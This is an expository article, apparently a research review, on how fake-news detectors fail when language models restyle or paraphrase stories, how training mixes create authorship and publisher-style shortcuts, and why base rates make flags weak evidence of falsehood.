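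A detector with a precision of 1.8 per cent can still help with some tasks. Fact-checkers who read only the flagged articles would find a false story in about one of every 57, instead of one of every 1,000, and would still find nine out of ten false stories, but they would have to read 50,850 articles. If the platform instead put a warning label on every flagged article, it would mislabel almost 50,000 true stories.

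### A perfect AI-text detector

An AI-text detector used in place of the fake-news detector could flag mostly true stories even if it were always right about whether a machine wrote them. If machines wrote all 1,000 false stories, which is a very generous assumption, and 10 per cent of the 999,000 true ones, perhaps because newsrooms used them for summaries, translations or match reports, the detector would flag 1,000 false stories and 99,900 true ones. Only about 1 per cent of the flagged articles would be false.

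The result depends on the shares assumed. About 9 per cent of the flagged articles would be false if machines wrote only 1 per cent of the true stories, but only 0.2 per cent would be false if machines wrote half of them. A flag multiplies the odds that a story is false by the share of false stories that machines wrote divided by the share of true stories that they wrote, so the same detector becomes a worse guide to truth as more honest writers use the tools. Once machines write the same share of both, the multiplier is 1, and a flag leaves the odds that a story is false at 1 to 999.

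## Tests of fake-news detectors on stories rewritten in a mainstream style

The best accuracy a style-based detector can reach falls as false stories come to sound like true ones. To measure how much accuracy real detectors lose, Wu and colleagues tested thirteen of them on news stories from three collections, each with equal numbers of true and false stories. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrite the false stories in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and the true ones in the style of a tabloid, either the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. A detector that relies on style would then pass false stories and flag true ones.

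PolitiFact, the smallest collection, has 450 political stories, and GossipCop has 7,916 stories about celebrities. The third, Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), has 7,500 articles, mainly on politics, and its false half is an equal mix of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Ten of the detectors were trained on four-fifths of each collection in the original wording. Four of these were designed specifically for fake news, and six were general language models given further training. The other three, GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and LLaMA2-13B, were larger language models that got no training for the task and were only asked whether a story was real or fake.

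The score is a macro F1, which averages the F1 for catching false stories and the F1 for recognising true ones. On a collection that is half false, random guessing scores about 50 and calling every story false scores 33. These are some of the scores before and after the change of style:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained on each collection | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
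| SAFE, a smaller network made for fake news | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5, untrained for the task | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, untrained for the task | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

All thirteen detectors lost macro F1 points on all three collections. The smallest drop was 2.6 points, and the largest was 38.3, for LLaMA2-13B on LUN. That left LLaMA2-13B with a macro F1 below 33. Because half the stories in the collection are false, a score that low means it misclassified more than half of them, which is worse than random guessing.

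One of the false stories claimed that cannabis oil is an effective treatment for cancer. RoBERTa flagged the original but not two restyled versions that made the same claim.

Wu and colleagues checked whether claims survive restyling, using a related set of rewrites in an objective tone. GPT-3.5 extracted the central claim of one version and judged whether the other version supported it, and it found support in 86 to 89 per cent of pairs. That is decent agreement, but GPT-3.5 had also done the rewriting, and the check didn't cover the tabloid versions, where a model seems more likely to add something untrue.

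### Why LUN fell furthest

RoBERTa lost 30 points on LUN, 11 on PolitiFact and only 3 on GossipCop. A detector that starts with a lower score has less room to fall, but this explains only a little of the difference. As a share of its points above 50, the score expected from guessing, RoBERTa lost 92 per cent on LUN, 30 per cent on PolitiFact and 13 per cent on GossipCop.

Wu and colleagues attribute the LUN result to the dataset itself. Satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a recognisable style, so a detector trained on LUN can do well by learning those styles, but what it learned then misleads it when the style changes. They also say that the training and test articles come from different publishers. Elsewhere they describe the split as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets, so it is unclear how much weight to give this second explanation.

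The results for different kinds of detector fit this explanation. Five of the six general language models ended up with scores between 52 and 56 on LUN, while two of the smaller networks made for fake news kept scores of 63 and 66. Wu and colleagues suggest that the general models are more prone to fit to style, which would make sense, since they have learned much more about how different kinds of writing sound.

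For GossipCop, the most likely reason for the small drop is that true and false celebrity stories sound alike to begin with. A detector trained on them would have to find other patterns, such as which celebrities or subjects come up in false stories, and these remain when the style changes. Such patterns are still shortcuts, because a detector that has learned that stories about a certain couple's divorce are usually false does not check whether a particular story is true.

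The untrained models had no chance to learn such patterns, so they had to rely on general ideas of how fake news sounds, which the restyling had reversed. Even on GossipCop, GPT-3.5's score fell by 17 points and LLaMA2-13B's by 28. Giving GPT-3.5 two or four labelled examples hardly changed its scores on restyled stories. Training LLaMA2-13B on the original GossipCop stories raised its score on the restyled ones from 25.8 to 47.8, which is still no better than guessing.

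### Two kinds of mistake in one score

The macro F1 mixes two failures. One is missing a false story that sounds like CNN, which is the danger that people usually have in mind. The other is raising a false alarm over a true story that sounds like the *National Enquirer*. Wu and colleagues do not report the two separately for the detectors, but their design gives a way to pull them partly apart, because they built four test sets, one for each pairing of a mainstream outlet with a tabloid. RoBERTa's scores on LUN were:

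| | False stories styled as CNN | False stories styled as *The New York Times* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True stories styled as the *National Enquirer* | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| True stories styled as *The Sun* | 68.3 | 69.5 |

The false stories are the same in both rows of a column, so the 16-point gap between the rows comes entirely from the true stories. Changing the mainstream outlet moved the score by only about one point. All thirteen detectors scored higher on LUN with *The Sun* than with the *National Enquirer*, by 2 to 18 points. The 30-point fall for RoBERTa is a poor estimate of how many more false stories the detector would miss, because more than half of the fall disappears if true stories imitate a different tabloid, and few people have a reason to rewrite a true story in a tabloid style to fool a detector.

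Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, reran the four test sets on three small, openly available models from 2023 and 2024, again without training them for the task. On the most damaging set, accuracy fell below 50 per cent for every combination of model and collection. For example, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on LUN fell from 87 per cent to 37 per cent.

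The models also kept giving their answers high probabilities. LLaMA-3-8B was well calibrated on the original LUN stories, with an average gap of 1.6 points between its stated probability and its accuracy. On the restyled stories the gap grew by about 32 points, because the stated probabilities stayed near 95 per cent while accuracy fell sharply. An editor who checked only the stories with low stated probabilities would have missed most of the mistakes.

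Singh and colleagues then compared rewrites in different tones. Sensational and emotional versions cut accuracy to between 58 and 83 per cent of its original level. Sober, neutral versions left the models' calibration nearly intact, and accuracy on GossipCop rose slightly. These results don't show that sober rewrites are harmless, because GPT-3.5 had rewritten the true stories as well as the false ones. A sober tone makes a model more likely to classify both as true, so it can miss more false stories but wrongly flag fewer true ones, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Singh and colleagues did not break their results down by true and false stories. They also note that one model produced all the rewrites, and that very sensational text might confuse the models on any task.

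### Emotional tone as an explanation

*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) tested milder rewording on short texts rather than full news stories. The texts were roughly 10,500 posts about COVID-19 and 12,800 statements by politicians from the LIAR collection. Three language models paraphrased both the true and the false texts, and seventeen detectors classified the results.

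On the COVID-19 posts, every detector scored lower on every paraphrased version, though mostly by small amounts. The F1 score of BERT, a forerunner of RoBERTa, fell from 93.0 to 92.2 on paraphrases by GPT, 90.2 on those by Llama and 87.7 on those by Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model. Pegasus's paraphrases also scored lowest on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, so some of the larger drop may come from posts that no longer made the same claim.

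Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on detectors' scores on LIAR. BERT scored slightly higher on paraphrases than on the originals, while another detector dropped from 25.8 to 22.9 on GPT's versions. LIAR has six labels, ranging from true to the most outrageous falsehoods. No detector scored above 27 on any version of it, so a difference of two or three points means little.

To investigate why detectors failed on paraphrased text, Das and Dodge picked an example from each collection that a detector classified correctly before paraphrasing and incorrectly afterwards. They used a program to estimate which words contributed to the detector's answers. The COVID-19 example contained words such as "hoax" and "misinformation", and BERT classified it as false. Llama's paraphrase was mildly positive in tone, with phrases such as "essential tip", and BERT classified it as true. Das and Dodge suggest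 that paraphrasing causes the detector's errors by changing a text's sentiment, meaning how positive or negative it sounds.

Changes in sentiment are a reasonable guess at why detectors misclassify paraphrased posts, but the evidence is thin. Only about 7 per cent of the COVID-19 posts that GPT paraphrased had a large change in sentiment, and the researchers did not test whether those were the posts that detectors got wrong. They present it only as a possible reason and call for a fuller study.

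A more direct test is to change a story's sentiment. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) starts from the idea that fake news tends to be negative and real news positive, and uses a language model to make false stories more positive and true ones more negative. RoBERTa's macro F1 fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop, where it had lost only 3 points in the style test. The detector evidently did depend on how the GossipCop stories sounded, but imitating CNN and the tabloids had not disturbed the features it relied on.

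Tahmasebi and colleagues also counted how individual judgements changed, which makes it possible to separate missed fakes from false alarms. They ran LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, on positive, negative and neutral versions of all the test stories. Adding up their counts for GossipCop gives:

| Version of the stories | False stories caught, out of 792 | True stories wrongly flagged, out of 792 |
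| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 267 | 159 |
| Neutral | 201 | 162 |
| Positive | 438 | 401 |
| Negative | 505 | 431 |

Strong emotion, whether positive or negative, made the model flag far more stories as false, whether or not they were. The study's starting idea was therefore wrong, because the model treats a neutral tone as a sign of truth. The neutral versions are also the closest to false stories written in wire-service style. On these versions, false alarms hardly changed, but the model caught about a quarter fewer false stories. It missed 128 of the 267 it had caught before and caught 62 it had previously missed.

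The model was a weak detector even on the original stories, where it flagged 34 per cent of the false ones and 20 per cent of the true ones, a gap of 14 points. On the neutral versions the gap was 5 points. The pattern was similar on the small PolitiFact set, where the number of false stories caught fell from 22 to 16 out of 45 and false alarms rose from none to 5. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, passed 99 per cent of the true GossipCop stories in their neutral versions but caught under 4 per cent of the false ones.

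An expert on misinformation compared 30 of the PolitiFact rewrites with their originals. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts of the original story. Negative rewrites had the lowest share that did so, 70 per cent, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound harsher. Some of the "false alarms" on negative versions of true stories may therefore be correct, since an altered quotation makes a story partly false.

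### Tests that contained only false stories

Chen and Shu left out true stories, so the only possible mistake was to judge a false one true. They compared how often people and models recognised 587 false items as false with how often they did so for machine-written versions of the same items.

Ten people, recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, labelled items as factual or nonfactual from their own impression on reading them. Each person judged 100 human-written false items from PolitiFact and 50 from each kind of ChatGPT version. Four language models did the same task on items from PolitiFact, GossipCop and CoAID, a collection about COVID-19. The best of the four was GPT-4, which answered both directly and after reasoning step by step. The table gives the percentage of false items that the readers and GPT-4 recognised as false:

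| | Human-written | Paraphrased | Rewritten in a serious tone | Expanded from the opening sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten readers, PolitiFact | 40.7 | 38.4 | 24.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4, PolitiFact | 48.6 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, PolitiFact | 62.6 | 56.0 | 53.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4, GossipCop | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, GossipCop | 26.3 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
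| GPT-4, CoAID | 52.7 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, CoAID | 81.0 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 52.7 |

Nine of the ten readers did worse on the rewritten items than on the human-written ones, so one or two careless readers can't explain the drop. Rewriting in a serious tone lowered their scores, while simple paraphrasing made almost no difference, which suggests that the readers were judging stories by how they sounded. Expansion lowered the scores further on PolitiFact, but it also let ChatGPT add new material, so it doesn't test style alone.

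GPT-4's detection rate fell by 14 points on the rewritten PolitiFact items. It didn't fall on GossipCop, but there was little room for a drop because GPT-4 had accepted 96 per cent of the false celebrity stories in their original wording. With reasoning, GPT-4 recognised more of the rewritten PolitiFact items than it did of the originals without reasoning. The CoAID figures are based on only 86 items, so the 6-point fall without reasoning amounts to about five items.

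The test included no true items, so these figures do not measure how well the readers or the models could tell true stories from false ones. A reader who called everything nonfactual would have scored 100 per cent. The readers scored 40.7 per cent on human-written items, which means that they mostly answered "factual", and they did so more often when the tone was serious, when their score fell to 24.2 per cent. They might have done the same for true stories. In that case a serious tone makes people more trusting, which is still a problem when the story is false, but does not make them worse at telling true stories from false ones.

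### How newer models do

All these detectors are now outdated. RoBERTa dates from 2019, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023, and even the two experiments from 2026 used small models from 2023 and 2024. The drops in performance are good evidence that detectors of that period relied on style, but they don't show how well the best current detectors perform.

Running the newest models on old collections such as PolitiFact and GossipCop would not settle much either. These have circulated for years, and Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *LiveFact* that models have probably seen such collections in training, along with the right answers, so a high score might come from memory. Their own test uses fresh news every month, and they also replace the names in a story with invented ones to see whether a model changes its answer.

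Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, built a collection of 6,798 machine-written articles meant to be false or misleading. They based most of them on claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already rated, and sorted the articles by how they depart from the truth. Some stories are entirely invented. Others start from a true claim and change a small detail, attach the claim to the wrong circumstances or invent a background for it.

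The table gives the percentage of articles that three models recognised as fake. A range covers the two halves of the collection, which went through different rounds of editing.

| Kind of falsehood | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.1 with reasoning (2025) | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story built around a false claim | 29 | 88–89 | 95 |
| Wholly invented story | 10–12 | 64–67 | 90–92 |
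| False story modelled on a real news article | 12–13 | 60–64 | 75–77 |
| True claim with an invented background | 1–2 | 46–56 | 70–78 |
| True claim in the wrong circumstances | 2 | 43–47 | 63–66 |
| True claim with a small detail changed | 1–2 | 46–52 | 61–66 |

GPT-4o let through nearly all the distorted stories, while Gemini 3 Flash caught about two-thirds of them. Gemini 3 Flash is itself about a year old, and newer models may well do better. Wang and colleagues say that the best models perform near the ceiling on fully fabricated stories but are still unreliable when a falsehood sits among accurate details. They credit explicit reasoning with some of the gain, but it helped mainly Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 did about as well without reasoning, and slightly better on the fully fabricated stories.

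The models did best on stories built around a known false claim, probably because they recognise the claim. Snopes has been publishing since 1994, and many language models must have been trained on a good deal of it. Recognising old claims is useful because hoaxes come back, but it is little evidence of how well the models would judge a claim that nobody has checked yet. The models did better on stories about AI and technology than on those about COVID-19 and public health, and GPT-5.1 was comparatively weak on local news. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker topics require regional or specialist knowledge that is rarer in training data.

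Style still matters for the newer models. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 found false stories harder to detect when a model had edited them to sound more like journalism or to include more true facts than when it had added invented experts and citations. An invented expert is another false detail that a model with broad knowledge can sometimes notice. When Gemini 3 Flash explained its correct answers, it mostly cited factual inconsistencies and wrong names, not style. This evidence is limited because a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer, and because another model sorted the explanations into categories.

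The labels are less reliable for the subtle cases. Two researchers reviewed 480 drafts and agreed on about 93.5 per cent of them, and after the team removed faulty items, about 96 per cent of the sample passed. But the fake label is based on how the researchers had a model write a story, not on a check of each claim. An article with one altered detail is mostly true, and a detector that accepts it as real arguably makes a smaller mistake than one that accepts a wholly invented story.

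Like Chen and Shu, Wang and colleagues included no true stories. The differences between the rows are still informative, since a model that flagged stories indiscriminately would flag every kind equally often. But flagging 66 per cent of distorted stories would be impressive if the same model flagged 5 per cent of true news, and nearly worthless if it flagged 60 per cent.

There is some evidence about that missing number for other recent models. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a study of systems that forecast events from the news, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave four models single passages from news reports and asked whether each passage was fabricated. All the passages were about events after the models' training ended.

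| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

Three of these models would have had perfect scores on a test set with no true stories. But the models also flagged many genuine passages, so for the four together, an alarm multiplies the odds that an item is false by only about 2.1. On a platform where one article in 1,000 is false, about one flagged article in 470 would be false. The test used short passages rather than whole articles, and the models could not look anything up, though readers of a breaking story often can't either.

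When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94 per cent of the time, so the invented passage usually seemed more suspicious to them than the others, even when they doubted several. They may have been detecting machine authorship rather than falsehood, since a language model had written every invented passage, while the genuine ones came from real news reports.

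## Why detectors also mark true machine-written stories as false

Wu and colleagues found that thirteen detectors did worse once a language model had restyled the stories. Su and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since their detectors caught nearly every false story that ChatGPT wrote and missed many that people wrote.

They trained ten detectors, two sizes each of RoBERTa, BERT and three similar language models, on celebrity stories from GossipCop. The training set had true stories by people, false stories by people and an equal number of false stories by ChatGPT. The tests used other celebrity stories and a small set of political ones from PolitiFact. Here are the results for two of the detectors, in per cent:

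| Detector and test set | ChatGPT's false stories caught | People's false stories caught | People's true stories passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-Large, celebrity | 99.9 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large, political | 100 | 68.0 | 30.4 |
| BERT-Base, celebrity | 99.3 | 66.6 | 87.5 |
| BERT-Base, political | 100 | 38.1 | 69.6 |

The political set has only 97 false stories by ChatGPT and 97 by people, but the gap in detection rates is far too big to be chance. BERT-Base caught all 97 of ChatGPT's and 37 of those written by people. Each of the ten detectors caught at least 97.9 per cent of ChatGPT's false stories on both sets.

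Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories, and ran the same detectors on the paraphrases. RoBERTa-Large marked only 24.2 per cent of the paraphrased celebrity stories as true, and the other nine detectors marked between 31 and 58 per cent as true. The paraphrases stayed very close in meaning to the originals, so errors that ChatGPT introduced probably explain few of the detectors' mistakes.

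Among celebrity stories written by people, RoBERTa-Large flagged 78 per cent of the false ones and 19 per cent of the true ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that a story was false by about 4. Among ChatGPT's stories, it flagged 99.9 per cent of the false ones and 76 per cent of the true ones, so a flag multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. The detector's near-perfect score on false machine-written stories is therefore little evidence that it can tell true from false in machine-written news.

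### How training creates the shortcut

Every machine-written story in the training set was false, so a detector could lower its error rate by recognising ChatGPT's style and labelling those stories false. Machine style became a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether a story is true.

Su and colleagues tested this explanation with two simple classifiers that use measurements of style, complexity and tone. They retrained the classifiers without most of the measurements on which ChatGPT's false stories differed from people's. On the celebrity stories, one classifier then caught 86.5 per cent of ChatGPT's false stories, down from 95.8, and 53.9 per cent of people's, up from 47.3. Both changes fit the explanation, but the classifier still did much better on ChatGPT's false stories, and it correctly identified fewer true stories (71.5 per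 cent, down from 77.1).

Differences in the training sets mostly explain the conflict with the findings of Wu and colleagues. Their collections date from before ChatGPT, so people wrote nearly all the training stories, and the detectors did not learn to treat machine style as a sign of truth or falsehood. They could learn how false stories by people tend to sound, and a rewrite in the style of CNN removes that signal. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the detectors had learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood, and ChatGPT was not told to imitate a respected newspaper.

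If this is right, a detector's typical mistake should depend on where machine-written stories appear in its training set:

| Machine-written stories in training | What machine style predicts | Expected mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Passing false stories that a model has restyled as mainstream news |
| Only among the false stories | "False" | Flagging true stories that a model wrote or polished |
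| Only among the true stories | "True" | Passing false stories that a model wrote |
| Among both | Little | Whatever other shortcuts the training set contains |

### Testing the prediction

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), two of whom were on the team, ran almost exactly this experiment in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*. They trained the same ten detectors on fifteen mixes, varying the machine-written share of the true stories (none, half or all) and of the false stories (five levels from none to all). The table shows the percentage of each kind of celebrity story that RoBERTa-Large labelled correctly after training on each of six mixes.

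| Machine-written part of the training set | True, by people | True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | False, by people | False, by ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| A third of the false stories | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 |
| All of the false stories | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| Half of the true stories | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
| All of the true stories | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
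| Half of the true and half of the false stories | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

The predictions for one-sided training sets hold up very well. Making a third of the false training stories machine-written cut the share of paraphrased true stories that passed as true from 80 to 22 per cent. When all the false training stories were machine-written, RoBERTa-Large effectively became an AI-text detector. It would probably have flagged the Millbrook paper's accurate summary of the council minutes and passed the resident's invented deaths. Putting the machine-written stories on the true side had the opposite effect, and the detector then caught as few as 4 per cent of ChatGPT's false stories.

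The "none" row fits less well. RoBERTa-Large was trained without any machine-written stories, yet it caught 85 per cent of ChatGPT's false ones, a higher share than it caught of false stories written by people. Eight of the ten detectors showed the same pattern. Su, Cardie and Nakov conclude that a detector can generalise to machine-written news without training on any.

I think the most likely reason is that ChatGPT wrote these false stories from the headline and description of an existing false story, without being told to sound like a mainstream outlet. They were still celebrity gossip, with plenty for a detector to recognise. So the table of expected mistakes needs a qualification. A mainstream style hides a false story from a detector trained on human writing only if the detector relies on style, and machine authorship alone doesn't hide it. Even in the test by Wu and colleagues, RoBERTa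 lost only 3 points on GossipCop, so the two results are fairly close for celebrity news. Su, Cardie and Nakov did not test stories restyled as mainstream news or use a collection like LUN, where restyling hurt detectors most.

The bottom row of the table is also odd, because RoBERTa-Large told ChatGPT's true and false stories apart better than it did people's. Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that truth may be easier to judge in machine-written news. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT paraphrased whole articles for the true stories but worked from a headline and description for the false ones. The false stories were shorter and more uniform in length, and the researchers note that length might help a detector identify them. If the detector relied on length, its 99 per cent result would not carry over to false stories that a model had paraphrased in full.

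### What retraining fixed and what it cost

To fix this, Su and colleagues proposed adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of true stories to the training set. RoBERTa-Large then correctly labelled 90.7 per cent of the paraphrased true celebrity stories as true, up from 24.2 per cent. It also caught 84.5 per cent of the false stories that people wrote, up from 78.0 per cent. All ten detectors improved on paraphrased true stories in both collections. Only one got worse at catching false stories that people wrote, dropping from 60 to 57 of the 97 political ones.

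These results leave out true stories by people, which detectors in the later experiment recognised less often after training on machine-written true stories. RoBERTa-Large correctly labelled 80.7 per cent of people's true stories when half of the false training stories were machine-written and all the true ones were by people. That fell to 66.6 per cent when half of the true training stories were machine-written as well. The other nine detectors also did worse, and the drops ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points.

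The proportions of true and false stories in the training sets may explain this. Before the change, two-thirds of the human-written training stories were true, so a human style was a mild sign of truth. Afterwards only half were true, so style no longer gave that clue. The detectors' earlier success on true human-written stories had probably come in part from this second shortcut, and losing it would also explain why they caught more of the false ones.

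Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training a detector only on human-written stories if it will be used on familiar kinds of news. For unfamiliar kinds, they suggest adding some machine-written stories, but a smaller share than the detector will encounter in use. Neither option seems to work very well on new topics. After training on human-written celebrity stories, RoBERTa-Large correctly labelled as true 83.7 per cent of the true celebrity stories written by people, but only 31.4 per cent of the true political ones.

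False alarms of this kind can affect anyone who uses a model honestly, including newspapers. When Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 US news articles and op-eds from two days in November 2026, one AI-text detector labelled 188 of them machine-written. *CrisisFake* (2026), a paper on social media posts during disasters, gives the example of a genuine victim who uses a model to translate a message or correct its grammar. A platform that rejected machine-written posts could silence that person, yet would let through a false rumour typed by hand.

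### When the publisher gives the answer away

Shortcuts don't need machine-written text. In a September 2026 audit of the Reuters collection, on which trained classifiers score above 98, Verma found three giveaways:

- The topic labels of true and false articles never overlap, which explains the perfect score from those labels alone.
- The agency's name appears in 99.2 per cent of the true articles and 0.04 per cent of the false ones.
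- About 19 per cent of the articles in an ordinary random test set also appear word for word in the training set.

Removing all three only lowered the F1 of a simple word-counting classifier from 99.4 to 98.1. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that the classifier relied on most, and it still scored 92.6. It reached 93.3 after training on only 543 articles, compared with about 27,000 in the full training set.

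The remaining differences were in house style, spread over thousands of small habits. The words that counted most towards "true" included "said" and the names of weekdays. Those that counted most towards "false" included "video", "featured" and "getty", which comes from the photo agency's credit line. A model that rewrites a false story as a wire report adds the same attributions and weekdays. Verma did not test rewritten stories, but a classifier like this would probably struggle with them.

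A stronger model made the problem worse. Verma trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on some topics and tested it on others. Its F1 fell from 99.9 to 25.9 because it labelled almost everything false in a test set where only 12 per cent of articles were false. The word-counting classifier that did best on the ordinary test fell much less, from 99.1 to 80.7. Part of each fall came from the smaller share of false articles in the new test set, but after Verma corrected for that, DistilBERT scored 69 and the simpler classifier 94. The usual test, on held-back articles from the training topics, did not reveal the problem, since DistilBERT scored 99.95 on it. Testing on later articles did not reveal it either, because Reuters kept the same house style.

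A rule based on the publisher's style and a rule based on the truth would score the same on this collection. A more powerful model just learns the easier rule more precisely, so a higher score on such a collection can be a sign of a worse detector.

Potthast and colleagues had the same problem in their BuzzFeed collection and took steps to avoid it. Of its 299 false or partly false stories, 291 came from strongly partisan publishers. A program that flagged every story from those publishers and passed every mainstream one would have caught all 291 and been right about 70 per cent of all the stories with factual content, without checking any claims. It would also have flagged all 458 true stories from the partisan publishers.

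That is why the researchers left the mainstream publishers out of their fake-news test, where the F1 was 46, against 78 for spotting partisan writing. They also found that false news was much closer in style to real news than either was to satire. Their classifiers are old and the collection is small, but the gap between 46 and Verma's 98 gives some idea of how much a detector can gain from recognising publishers.

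The pattern extends beyond these two collections. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) examined whether seven detectors relied on shortcuts based on sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is, using 16 collections. According to Lai's summary, the detectors got much worse when the researchers introduced such shortcuts into the data.

### Why true celebrity news looks false to some models

Even without training to detect false news, large language models may have general associations about which kinds of news to believe. In May 2026, Lai tested whether four of these models flag true entertainment news as false more often than true hard news. The models received only the text of 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories from GossipCop. Lai then gave them 50 of the entertainment stories again, rewritten as hard news by DeepSeek-V3.2.

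| Model | True entertainment stories flagged | True hard-news stories flagged | Flagged among the 50 originals | Flagged among the 50 rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 | 1 |

Two of the models were clearly more likely to mark true stories as false when they were entertainment news. The gossipy style is probably not the whole reason, because rewriting the stories in a sober style didn't clear most of the false alarms. After the rewrites, DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped three false alarms and raised three new ones. GPT-5.2 dropped two and raised seven, though a split that uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

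The test is too small to rule out a modest effect of style. The rewrites were also shorter and less detailed than the originals, and machine-written, any of which might make a story look less credible and cancel out the benefit of a sober tone. DeepSeek-V3.2 also changed its answer on 94 of its 249 false alarms on entertainment stories when Lai repeated the same question, so a few changed answers among 50 rewrites are weak evidence.

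Lai then read the one-sentence reasons that the two stricter models gave for 85 of their false alarms. In 29 cases the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, in 21 it dismissed entertainment journalism as unreliable, and in 6 it did both. The other 29 fitted neither pattern. One person did the sorting, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Still, both patterns concern a story's subject and genre, which a change of tone does not alter.

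Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge as a fact-checker who specialises in entertainment news removed 77 of the 155 false alarms that remained after the question was repeated. The model didn't become noticeably more lenient towards false stories. It caught 51.3 per cent of 347 false entertainment stories with the ordinary question and 53.9 per cent with the new one. The same change didn't help GPT-5.2 overall in a small trial, where it corrected 3 of 33 false alarms but turned 7 correct answers into wrong ones.

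Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash look much better, with hardly any false alarms on either kind of news. But Lai did not report how many false stories they caught, and a model that labeled every story true would also raise no false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash does not do that, since it caught most of the false articles in the test by Wang and colleagues. The age of the GossipCop stories may also have helped, because a model that can recall the real events doesn't need to rely on a story's genre.

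## Tests of whether machine authorship can be detected, and what it says about truth

RoBERTa-Large was meant to detect falsehood, but when every false story in its training set came from ChatGPT, it learned to detect machine authorship instead. Schuster and colleagues had already separated the two tasks in 2020 by training the same detector for each in turn. They used the classifier from Grover, a 2019 language model for news, which was designed to spot machine-written articles.

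To test whether truth could be detected, the researchers started with CNN articles paired with questions about their content. Grover added a short answer to the end of each article. The researchers discarded the 29 per cent of answers that made no sense, labelled the rest true or false, and deleted the sentence in each article that contained the real answer. Because Grover wrote both the true and the false answers, a detector could not use machine style to tell them apart.

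The detector was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for always choosing the more common label. Part of the gain probably came from length. One false statement made an answer false, so longer answers were false more often, and a simple program that used only length was right 56 per cent of the time. When the false answers were ten words or shorter, the detector's accuracy was 62 per cent. Its F1 score on all the answers was also 71, slightly above that of the volunteer who judged from the text alone and well below that of the volunteer who could look things up.

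In another test, researchers inverted a few statements in each of a set of *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting a "not" or "no". The detector was right 53 per cent of the time with two statements inverted, barely better than guessing, and 65 per cent with ten. A journalist had written almost every word of these articles, so an AI-text detector would be right to call them human-written even when they were false. Human readers, who saw the negations highlighted, recognised only 59 per cent of the articles with two inversions as false. Some of the articles they missed may not have been false, because the added word changed the meaning in only 60 per cent of them.

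The same detector did far better at recognising machine writing. In each row of this table, it had first trained on examples of the same kind:

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Articles by a machine and articles by people | 94% |
| News articles with one machine-written sentence at the end and articles entirely by people | 95% |
| False answers by a machine and true answers by people | 83% |
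| False answers by a machine and true answers by a machine | 71% |
| Articles with two inverted statements and the originals | 53% |

Accuracy falls by 12 points between the third and fourth rows, which differ only in whether the honest writers also used a language model. A test that leaves out honest uses of models will therefore make an AI-text detector look like a good detector of falsehood. Schuster and colleagues argue that the gap arises because people change their style when they deceive, while a language model writes in much the same style whether its user wants a true sentence or a false one.

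### From short posts in 2024 to whole documents in 2026

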